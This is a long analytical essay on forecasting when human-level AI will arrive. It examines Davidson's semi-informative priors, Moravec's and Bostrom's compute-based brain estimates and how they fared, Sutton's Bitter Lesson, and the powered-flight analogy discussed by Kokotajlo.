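Davidson chose *f* by looking at four reference classes, each of which resembles AGI in a different way.

He thought the most informative comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed eleven successful scientific and technological advances, with a median completion time of 75 years, and tried to correct for the failed projects the list left out. His conservative estimate was a 25% chance of success in a century of effort, which implies *f* = 1/300. A more optimistic estimate, even odds after fifty years, implies 1/50. He found it hard to justify anything below 1/3,000.

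He used two of the other classes to set upper limits on *f*. Scientific fields are trying to build many transformative technologies at once, so a high *f* would predict several successes every decade, which is too many. This suggested keeping *f* below 1/100. Technologies that transform work and society have been extremely rare. If there have been two in history, and the chance of another depends on how much technological progress happens each year, *f* should be below about 1/130.

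The best data came from mathematics, where an unsolved notable conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. But Davidson considered this reference class the least relevant, since proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

He chose a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. He described all these arguments as fairly weak and thought that reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon, of which only the last has been achieved. A forecaster who groups AGI with these ambitions would choose a much lower *f* than one who compares it with the successes of chemistry and medicine. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) also identifies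 the choice of classes as one of the biggest influences on the result.

### Years, research or compute

The calculation so far treats each year as one trial, so the small amount of research done in 1957 counts as much as the far larger amount done in 2020. Counting trials by the amount of research seems more natural, but it can change the forecast greatly.

Suppose that each researcher-year (one person working for a year) is a trial with the same chance of success. If *n* researcher-years have failed, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one success in the next *n* at *n*/(2*n* + 1), which is almost exactly one half when *n* is large. This holds whether the first *n* took ten years or a thousand, and a fast-growing field can complete the next *n* quickly. The same is true if each trial is a fixed amount of compute.

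Davidson used the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers, 11.4% a year over two decades, to estimate growth in the number of researchers. At that rate, total researcher-years double about every six and a half years. Laplace's rule therefore gives even odds of human-level AI within about six and a half years if trials are researcher-years, but within about 65 years if they are calendar years since 1956. When Davidson tested the rule with single researcher-years as trials, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 was 71%. He considered this figure untrustworthy because the rule still gave the first trial a 50% chance of success.

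Counting this way has a more basic problem. Steady growth of 11.4% would have doubled the total about ten times between 1956 and 2020. The forecaster would have given roughly even odds of success at each doubling and seen ten failures in a row, which should happen about once in a thousand tries. A forecaster who thinks the job was always going to need a huge amount of work can explain the early failures by choosing a tiny *f*, but the chance of success in the next doubling is then less than one half. If the number of past trials equals 1/*f*, for example, the chance is only about one third.

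Davidson prefers to treat each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. He starts from Charles Jones's economic model of research, in which technology improves at the rate d*A*/d*t* = δ*LA*^φ. *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects the productivity of new research. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, which suggests that φ is less than 1. In that case, *A* ends up proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ), so each 1% increase in the total raises *A* by a fixed percentage. He then assumes that each such rise in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

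Under this definition, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts as much as going from a million to two million. That suits a forecaster who doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI needs. If research grows by the same percentage each year, the next doubling after ten failed ones has about a 1 in 11 chance of producing AGI, and counting calendar years gives the same result. The two methods differ only if research grows at an unusual rate or its growth rate changes.

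Davidson's estimate does rise because AI research has grown unusually fast. He took 4.3% a year, the average growth in US researchers from 1930 to 2014, as the normal rate. AI research has grown at 11%, about 2.6 times that rate, so he counts each calendar year as about 2.6 trials. That gives roughly 164 failed trials by 2020 and 41 more trials by 2036. With *f* = 1/300, the chance of success by 2036 is 41/(299 + 164 + 41), or about 8%, double the estimate from calendar years.

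Davidson also counted 1% increases in the compute used for the largest training run so far. That compute grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between a dollar's worth of 1956 computing and GPT-3. In his low scenario, the largest run costs $100 million by 2036, and in his high scenario it costs $100 billion. After allowing for cheaper chips, the two scenarios add about 3.3 and 6.3 factors of ten. The time-invariant rule then gives 3.3/21 and 6.3/24, or 16% and 26%, and his most optimistic settings for this method give the same figures. His central estimate for compute was 15%, although it was based partly on guesses about how much compute AGI requires.

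| What counts as a trial | Low *f* | Central *f* | High *f* | High *f*, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are chances of AGI by 2036, and the low and high columns also use low and high forecasts of growth in research and compute. Davidson combined the ways of counting by giving each an initial weight of 30% and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted the weights towards the versions that had given the highest probability to the failures up to 2020. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Pessimistic inputs gave 1% and 5%, and optimistic ones gave 18% and 35%.

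The record of failures affects the forecast most by shifting the weights on different values of *f*. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal confidence in *f* = 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. After 64 failures, the weight on 1/10 has dropped from a third to 7%. Early optimism can even lower the forecast. If the forecaster also starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, then *f* = 1/50 gives a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, but *f* = 1/10 gives only 5.9%, because someone who expected quick success will take its absence as stronger evidence that AGI is impossible.

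### Whether the trials are alike

The most common objection to a model with a constant chance of success from the first attempt is that technology improves, so a year of work in 2020 was more likely to succeed than one in 1957. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, even if thousands of people had worked on it for centuries. By the nineteenth century, inventors had the materials and the electrical knowledge, which made success much more likely.

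Treating each attempt as having the same chance of success is sometimes reasonable, though. When Thomas Edison's team tested one plant fibre after another for a lamp filament, each test was a bit like a lottery ticket. But these tests came late in the history of electric lighting, when everything else a bulb needed was already available. The model seems to fit that last search much better than it fits the whole history.

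Davidson accepts that the chance of success wasn't constant, and he tried more realistic models. In one, AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, so success is nearly impossible at first and becomes more likely later. When he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, the forecast for 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. When the achievements had to happen in order, the yearly chances after about fifty years were also similar, within a factor of two.

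These results come from models that assume only that at least one step is missing, which leaves open the possibility that AGI is a single step away. The forecast would be lower if we knew that five hard steps remained. So the tests answer the objection that the early years were hopeless, but they don't show that progress since then has brought success near.

Another response is to start counting failures later. Davidson considered starting in 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy as much computing power as one estimate of the human brain's. If nobody could have succeeded before then, the earlier failures are uninformative. Starting in 2000 raises the forecast from Laplace's rule for success by 2036 from 20% to 43%. With *f* = 1/300, the forecast rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because the earlier failures had barely lowered it.

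That small change probably understates the importance of hardware, because moving the start-time removes old failures but leaves *f* unchanged. Anyone who thinks weak computers were the main obstacle should also think a year of work with strong ones is more likely to succeed, and so should raise *f* for the later period. This requires a view about what held the field back, which we can't infer from the record of failures.

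The count could also start much earlier, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting every year since 5000 BC lowers the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted years by their technological progress, the period before 1956 amounted to 139 modern years, and the forecast with *f* = 1/300 was 3.1%.

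One academic reviewer of the report objected instead to its reliance on a single probability. He thought its central figure was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, but he wouldn't have bet money on it. A single probability doesn't show whether a coin is known to be fair or has a completely unknown bias, and AGI is much more like the coin with the unknown bias. He would have kept a set of priors with a degree of confidence in each, and he worried about events that no list of inputs includes, such as a government hostile to AI research. Davidson agreed that the model probably leaves out such unknowns. The objection seems right about how much to trust the 8%, but it gives no reason to raise or lower the figure.

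### Signs of nearness and the years since 2020

Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, never seen a chess program or a chatbot, and received only annual reports on AI's inputs and on whether anyone had built AGI. The forecast is meant as a starting point for people to adjust when they look at what AI can do.

Sometimes the adjustment should replace the starting point completely. If Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone, a forecaster doesn't need to calculate a prior from the history of phones. Davidson says something similar about projects whose progress can be measured reliably or that would give obvious warning signs, such as building a large civilisation on Mars. In 2021 he thought his near-term figures were too high because the best systems were still far from AGI. Assuming no chance of AGI before the end of 2025 lowered his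 central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

The calendar-year version shows why waiting lowers the forecast. With *f* = 1/300, five more failures reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 11/379, or 2.9%. Almost all of the drop comes from having 11 years left instead of 16, since the estimated chance for any single year only falls from 1/364 to 1/369. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* proves more generally that if the hazard rate is always above zero, every uneventful day lowers the chance that the event will happen by a fixed deadline.

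So the isolated forecaster would have grown less hopeful about 2036 during the same five years in which language models improved greatly. Their annual reports on compute, however, would have shown rapid growth. In Davidson's low scenario, the largest training run grows by a factor of about 2,000 between 2020 and 2036. GPT-4's estimated training compute is already about 70 times his figure for GPT-3. Measured in factors of ten, that is more than half of the scenario's growth in only three years. Anyone using the compute version today therefore needs new forecasts of compute. The faster growth means that more trials have already failed, but it may also mean that many more will take place by 2036.

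Someone who has seen today's AI systems can adjust the estimate with Bayes' rule. Suppose they start with a 4% probability of AGI by 2036, which is odds of 1 to 24, and judge that AI as capable as today's was five times as likely to exist by now if AGI is coming by then as it would be otherwise. The odds become 5 to 24, and the probability rises to 17%. If they think the ratio is twenty, the probability rises to 45%. If they think the approach behind today's systems won't lead to AGI, it hardly changes. The record of failures gives the 4%, but the ratio depends on why the earlier attempts failed and whether the newer systems have overcome the same obstacle.

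## The view that researchers lacked computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought AI's early attempts failed because the computers were far too slow. He reached this view in the 1970s at Stanford, where he was writing a thesis on a robot that could see. Each image from the robot's camera had about a million points. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalls that the laboratory's computer took seconds just to go through every point, minutes to find a few patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does vastly more in a tenth of a second.

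John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory, believed that existing computers lacked only the right programs. He still believed this decades later, writing in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. Moravec (1998) argues in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that almost none of this improvement reached AI programs. A typical AI program had about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) of computing power in both 1960 and 1990, which he estimates barely matches an insect's nervous system.

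| Period | Typical AI computer | Rough price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a 1990s supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

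Funders bought the few early AI centres the largest computers of the day, then bought them cheaper ones as interest faded. Funding improved somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were sharing it, so as prices fell, the field got more computers rather than faster ones. Moravec adds that some researchers didn't ask for more speed, partly from habit and partly because they thought the early machines should have been enough.

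By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer was so cheap that researchers had no reason to look for a cheaper one, and as costs kept falling they finally bought faster machines instead. AI programs ran at about 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years computers began to read printed text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so at 1 MIPS it would have needed almost five years.

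Moravec also argues that the amount of computing power determines which methods look best. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were carefully written by hand. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, good programs for reading text appeared that used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs that learned the letters from examples did better. If this is right, the shortage of power also helps explain why researchers spent so long writing rules by hand, since learning methods would have performed badly on their computers.

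The flat line is only approximate. Moravec says that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s. Jaime Sevilla's statement that training compute kept growing before 2010 also suggests that computing power did not stand completely still, although training compute can grow just by running the same computer for longer. But even a tenfold error would be small next to the 100,000-fold improvement that AI programs mostly did not benefit from.

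### Chess as the exception

If slow computers held back most of AI, work on a problem that always had fast ones should have advanced steadily. Moravec's example is chess. Computer companies, including IBM, Control Data and Cray, lent chess programmers their best machines because a win was good advertising. From 1956 to 1997, chess programs' ratings rose from about 800, a beginner's level, to over 2,700, a world champion's level. Moravec credits a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

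Later measurements support him. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) traces chess programs from 1957 to 2019, when the computing power they used grew by a factor of 10⁸. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, about half the gap between a master and a grandmaster. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in the programs' playing strength.

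That 88% probably overstates the importance of hardware. Computing power and programming ideas improved over the same six decades, so the calculation attributes some of the gains from better ideas to hardware. Thompson and colleagues also cite a test indicating that a modern chess program, limited to a single 1994 personal computer, would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Such computers were on sale several years before IBM's Deep Blue, a far more powerful machine, beat him.

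This is good evidence for McCarthy's view that programmers were short of ideas. He thought that whenever a computer needed a huge amount of calculation to match a person, its programmers didn't understand how to do the task efficiently. He complained that computer chess had become what genetics would be if scientists bred fruit flies to win races. But people developed the modern program over the decades after 1994, on much faster computers that made it easier to try out ideas. So the test shows that the old hardware could have run a better program, but not that anyone was likely to find one using it.

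### Whose computer matters

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether AI's progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one available to any AI researcher. If it depended on the typical computer, the field could have sped up by firing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the most powerful one, Moravec had to show that this hadn't improved either. Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

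Moravec replied that AI never had enough money for a real supercomputer. Nearly all supercomputers went to designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. A few AI laboratories did receive Connection Machines, but found them hard to use. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop computer.

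Moravec calculated that pooling all the equipment at 1% of the sites would have given each of them 100 times as much computing power. That would have put them about seven years ahead, but he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's own logic the plan would still speed up progress, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the sites leaves each with ten times as much as before.

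Moravec then conceded that if a few researchers were given very powerful computers, other bottlenecks would appear. In his simple model, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a standard computer has 100 MIPS in the first year, and the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with standard computers each have enough power by year 20. If the same budget pays for fewer people with better computers, 500 researchers have enough by year 19, 125 by year 17, and ten by year 14. But he didn't think ten people could get through all the necessary trial and error in time, because many discoveries depend on luck and a larger group can make more attempts.

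Hanson answered that the model was incomplete without the number of trials AI needed and a description of how the rate of successful trials depended on both people and machines. If extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

The exchange weakens Moravec's claim that the field "marked time" for thirty years. If AI needs a lot of trial and error as well as fast computers, some of the work done on 1 MIPS machines presumably contributed to later progress. His claim that computing power was scarcer than trial and error is easier to defend.

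Hanson also objected to Moravec's examples of progress that followed computer speed, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these problems because they seemed to need so much computing. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs mainly lacked knowledge, and Hanson saw no particular reason for progress on those to follow speed. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster computers would help to acquire that knowledge, Moravec said only that computing power was the "pacing factor" under current circumstances. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for gathering the data. Language models later got much of their knowledge from the web.

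### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS comes from comparing the brain with a piece of nervous tissue whose job programmers already knew how to do. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye:

- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each comparable detection.
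- Doing the retina's job therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions per second, which is a billion, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. It also assumes that very efficient programs can imitate the combined behaviour of groups of about a thousand neurons, since 1,000 instructions per second per neuron is probably too few to simulate each neuron separately. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec calls the estimate "a risky extrapolation" that must be used until there is a better one.

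Anders Sandberg, another commentator on Moravec's paper, doubted that the retina was typical, because it is flat and highly optimised. He also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons would reduce the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. But when Sandberg counted signals between small columns of cells in the cortex, he got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec defended volume as the better measure because evolution can produce one large neuron or two small ones with the same resources.

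These estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of up to 10,000. If computing power keeps doubling every year, an error that large would shift the predicted date when computers match the brain by only about 13 years.

Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently, and the same reasoning could have explained a hundredth or a thousandth. The later program that could match Kasparov on a 1994 personal computer would imply a far smaller fraction.

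Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 100 million MIPS within about a decade of 1998. But he didn't think anyone would spend tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. So he focused on when such a computer would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

### Bostrom's dates

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom used Moravec's estimate as a lower bound on the brain's computing power and calculated an upper bound from individual neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (connections), and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second. At five bits a signal, this comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second.

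The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching Bostrom's lower bound of 10¹⁴ would take about six doublings, and reaching his upper bound of 10¹⁷ would take about sixteen. Assuming that computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, he expected computers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years to get machines that powerful.

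He also used the estimate to explain AI's slow progress. In the 1970s, AI researchers had computers with about the power of an insect's nervous system, and they got roughly insect-level intelligence. The hardware was too weak for human-level AI, however good the programs were. Since better hardware was coming, he concluded that AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s had little bearing on its future chances.

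The shortage of computing power is a good reason not to extrapolate directly from AI's first fifty years. But it isn't evidence that the other obstacles were small, because more computing power may have been necessary for progress without being sufficient.

Bostrom thought that researchers could create the software by copying the brain's basic learning rules and letting the program learn most of the rest from experience. He made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough for this by about 2012. In a 2008 postscript, he gave superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. He explained that he had meant only to outline the case for an early date, not to deny that there was also a case against it.

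### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his own forecasts changed:

| Date of forecast | Operations per second needed | When the hardware would be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | In about ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | In about twenty years, in a supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories received |
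| 1988 | 10¹³ | By about 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

His estimate of the computing power needed grew a hundredfold, but at one doubling a year this accounts for only about seven years of delay. Most of the delay came from his assumption about spending, which changed from a national crash programme to computers that ordinary people could afford.

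Critics often cite a different date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) has an imaginary Moravec announce in 1988 that "strong AI" will arrive in about 2010. Moravec's book *Mind Children* gave a similar date for hardware. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. He summarizes the book as predicting humanlike performance from $10,000 computers in forty years, or about 2028. Readers can easily mistake the hardware date for an AI date because Moravec argued that AI keeps pace with hardware.

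2010 was slightly too cautious as a hardware forecast. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, which is above Moravec's later, higher estimate for the brain. That date was within the range Bostrom had given.

Human-level AI didn't follow. Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough in 2005 and no major one in 2008. If progress depended on the most powerful computer in the world, it should have been obvious soon afterwards. The record better fits the view that AI depends on cheap computers, since few AI researchers had access to anything like Blue Gene/L. The answer to Hanson's question about whose computer matters therefore shifts the date when the forecast should have come true by about 25 years.

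Another reason 10¹⁴ operations per second wasn't enough is that Moravec's estimate is for running a program that already has a person's abilities, and finding that program can take far more computing. At that speed, the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 would have taken about 100 years, and GPT-4's estimated total would have taken over 6,000. Later forecasters have tried to estimate the training requirement directly. Moravec did expect big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own, to learn from large sets of examples and then copy the results into many cheaper machines.

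His forecasts for robots were less accurate. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected four generations of robots, one per decade. The first, due between 2000 and 2010, would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, using a computer that performed a billion operations per second. Robots that learned from experience would follow in the 2010s, robots that rehearsed their actions in simulation in the 2020s, and robots that reasoned like people in the 2030s.

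By 1998 he admitted that household robots were the "one big exception" to the success of his short-term forecasts. The companies he had hoped would develop them had failed to attract customers. He now expected small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005 and versatile robots by 2010. In 2004 the company Seegrid was building vehicles that steered themselves by sight using about a billion operations per second, the power he had specified for his first generation of robots. He had equated this power with a reptile's brain in 1991, but by 2004 he equated it with a guppy's.

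So the hardware for the first generation arrived on time, but the ability to cook and clean did not. This forecast failed more clearly than the one for human-level AI, because it didn't depend on supercomputers that researchers couldn't get.

Moravec also got the order partly wrong. He pictured computing power as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. It had covered arithmetic, was reaching chess and theorem-proving, and would cover movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction last. Physical skills have indeed been slow to develop. But language models learned to hold a conversation long before any robot could run a kitchen, whereas he had planned for robots to learn to get around the physical world first.

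### Where the program comes from

The failure of the robots suggests that fast hardware doesn't guarantee the software AI needs. Włodzisław Duch, a physicist who studied neural networks, had objected in 1998 that AI needed the right structure as well as speed, including ways to represent complex knowledge, time and space. Japan's national computing project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, but little came of it. Chess was an easy case because programmers already knew the basic method, searching through possible moves.

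Moravec answered that most AI researchers still underestimated scale. A human brain is only about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. The researchers of the slow decades had needed a hundred million times more computing power than they had. He also thought that trial and error would produce the software, because evolution had built minds in small, useful steps and engineers could copy some of the results.

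In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and reward, replies more directly that researchers don't have to write most of the program. He argues that they need general methods that turn more computing into better performance, and he names two, search and learning.

He thinks one pattern has recurred for seventy years. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress levels off. Eventually a simpler method that uses much more computing overtakes their program. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human ideas of strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods like the Bakers' beat programs full of facts about words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

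Sutton argues that researchers mistakenly planned around the computing they had at the time. Available computing stays roughly constant during a single project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But "massively more computation" becomes available soon afterwards, and researchers who planned for it outperform those who didn't.

This advice fits the years after 1990 better than the years before. If Moravec is right, someone who started work on a learning method in 1965 would have waited 25 years, most of a career, for a computer much faster than 1 MIPS. Writing rules by hand may have been reasonable for people who needed results on the computers they had, even though it didn't lead to human-level AI.

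Sutton also chose examples in which the general method won, and he doesn't count the general methods that received more computing and still failed. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that the lesson "keeps winning" but asks where its limits are, since general methods may work only on a certain range of problems.

Go shows how much the method matters. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as the chess computer Deep Blue. After one move by each player, chess has about 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000. A Go program that examined every possibility couldn't have used 7,500 times the power to look even one more move ahead for each side. Go programs needed to learn which positions were promising, partly by playing against themselves. This learning took a great deal of computing, but researchers also had to work out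 how to make it happen.

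## The view that breakthroughs come when the last missing component matures

Moravec's case for computing power is an instance of a more general claim about inventions. Most inventions need several enabling technologies at once and don't work if any one of them falls short. Once the limiting component is good enough, somebody makes the invention work fairly soon. If this is right, a long record of failure may show only that a component was missing, and it is poor evidence about how much longer the wait will be.

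### How steady growth produces a sudden result

Suppose a machine works only if one of its components reaches a certain level of performance, and this performance doubles every two years. When the component is at 1% of the required level, the machine is useless. But the component only has to improve a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or 13 years.

| Years from now | Component's performance, as a share of what the machine needs | Does the machine work? |
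|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | No |
| 4 | 4% | No |
| 8 | 16% | No |
| 12 | 64% | No |
| 14 | 128% | Yes |

If the component started at a millionth of the required level, it took about 27 years to reach 1%. People who watched only the machine saw it fail completely for those 27 years. A fractional-progress estimate based on the component would also mislead them, because it would put the total time at 2,700 years when the component has already completed about 13 of the 20 doublings it needs.

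The component keeps improving at the same pace when the machine starts to work. The result is sudden only because the machine is useless below the threshold. An aeroplane that can lift 90% of its weight stays on the ground. A chess program with 90% of the computing power it needs to beat the world champion still plays excellent chess, which is why progress in chess looked gradual. It isn't obvious whether human-level AI is more like the aeroplane or the chess program, since a system that can do half of a person's job is already useful.

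When an invention needs several components, its date depends on the one that will be ready last. That may not be the one furthest behind today, so a forecast has to consider how fast each component is improving as well as how far it has to go. A component at 1% of its required level that doubles every two years will be ready in about 13 years, while one at 50% that doubles every twenty years will take 20.

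### Powered flight

The aeroplane is the standard example. By 1799 the English engineer George Cayley had sketched a flying machine with fixed wings, a tail and a separate means of propulsion. But an aeroplane's engine has to help lift its own weight, and the steam engines of the time were far too heavy.

Lighter steam engines got people briefly off the ground. In 1890 Clément Ader's steam-powered machine travelled about 50 metres in France, roughly 20 centimetres above the ground, and he had no good way to steer it. In 1894 Hiram Maxim tested an enormous steam-powered machine in England on a track with guard rails to hold it down. It lifted hard enough to break a rail, and he shut off the steam. Otto Lilienthal worked on the wings instead and made about 2,000 flights in gliders, which he steered by shifting his body. He died in 1896 after a glider crash.

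Wilbur and Orville Wright decided that control was the main unsolved problem. They learned to twist the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, and they combined this with a movable rudder and an elevator at the front. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they expected from published figures, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small model wings. Their 1902 glider flew well, and its pilot could control it. They now needed an engine and propellers.

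Charles Taylor, the mechanic at the Wright brothers' bicycle shop, built the engine from rough sketches and first ran it in February 1903. According to Museums Victoria, it weighed 140 pounds and produced just over 11 horsepower, or about 130 watts per kilogram. *Wright Engines & Props* gives 12 horsepower at the start and about 180 pounds including water and oil, or 110 watts per kilogram. On 17 December 1903, this engine kept a piloted aeroplane in the air for 59 seconds.

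Engines kept improving, so within a few years a less efficient aeroplane could also have flown. The brothers' third engine produced 18 to 25 horsepower and weighed 180 pounds without water and oil, according to *1904-05 Wright Engines*. That is about 165 to 230 watts per kilogram.

But Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, wasn't held back by his engine in 1903. It produced about 52 horsepower, more than four times as much as the Wrights' engine, and weighed roughly the same. On 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew, his aeroplane fell into the Potomac River straight after launch. The aeroplane was structurally weak and gave its pilot little control.

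Without a light engine, the Wrights' skill with gliders could not have produced a powered flight. But the engine wasn't sufficient, because somebody also had to learn to build and control the rest of the machine. The availability of light engines better explains why nobody flew in 1850 than why the Wrights flew in 1903 and Langley didn't.

### Birds, brains and planes

Daniel Kokotajlo applies this history to AI in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He imagines an optimist in the late 1800s who expects flying machines within a few years of engines matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. A sceptic objects that nobody understands how birds flap, respond to tiny eddies in the air and soar long distances without moving their wings. The sceptic adds that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds. The optimist was right, even though the sceptic's facts were mostly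 true.

Kokotajlo then has the same two people argue about AI. The optimist expects human-level AI within a few years of when engineers can train a neural network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. The sceptic lists ways brains differ from such networks.

Before he had any data, Kokotajlo guessed that engine power per weight was the key to flight. He then found that the Wrights' engine had about the same power per weight as bird muscle. In figures that a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected for other engines, power per weight rose over time, and flight arrived at about the time engines caught up with birds. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented.

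This is better evidence than a variable chosen to fit the data, although Kokotajlo already knew when people first flew. The data are also incomplete, because Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. For most of the steam engines, he had only the weight of the whole locomotive, which makes those engines look somewhat worse than they were.

Kokotajlo's main conclusion is that the complexity, mystery and efficiency of the human brain are almost no evidence that building powerful AI will be hard. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough for powerful AI. Human brains would still look as they do, because a brain that large would need ten times the energy and make birth even harder. A childhood ten times longer would give people more experience to learn from, but also more chances to die before having children. Natural selection therefore favours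 intricate, efficient brains even if crude, large ones could do the same things.

A sceptic who points to some property of the brain therefore has to show both that AI needs it and that engineers won't achieve it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo's example is that people learn from far less data than neural networks do. This alone proves little, since aeroplanes are useful even though they use energy far less efficiently than birds.

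Kokotajlo also sketches a stronger version of the argument. Jobs such as running a company or designing new chips offer few examples to learn from, and mistakes in them are expensive, so AI that learned slowly might never do them well. Researchers have tried for decades to make networks learn from less data, and larger networks improve too slowly to close the gap. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but isn't convinced. He suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that controlling an aeroplane would take decades.

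He also argues that extra power makes the design problem easier, so that with engines a hundred times stronger, people could have flown without the Wrights' insights. His example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight hung low for stability. But hanging the weight low doesn't stabilise such a craft, as he later admitted. His general point may still be right, but the example suggests that extra power can leave the problem of control unsolved.

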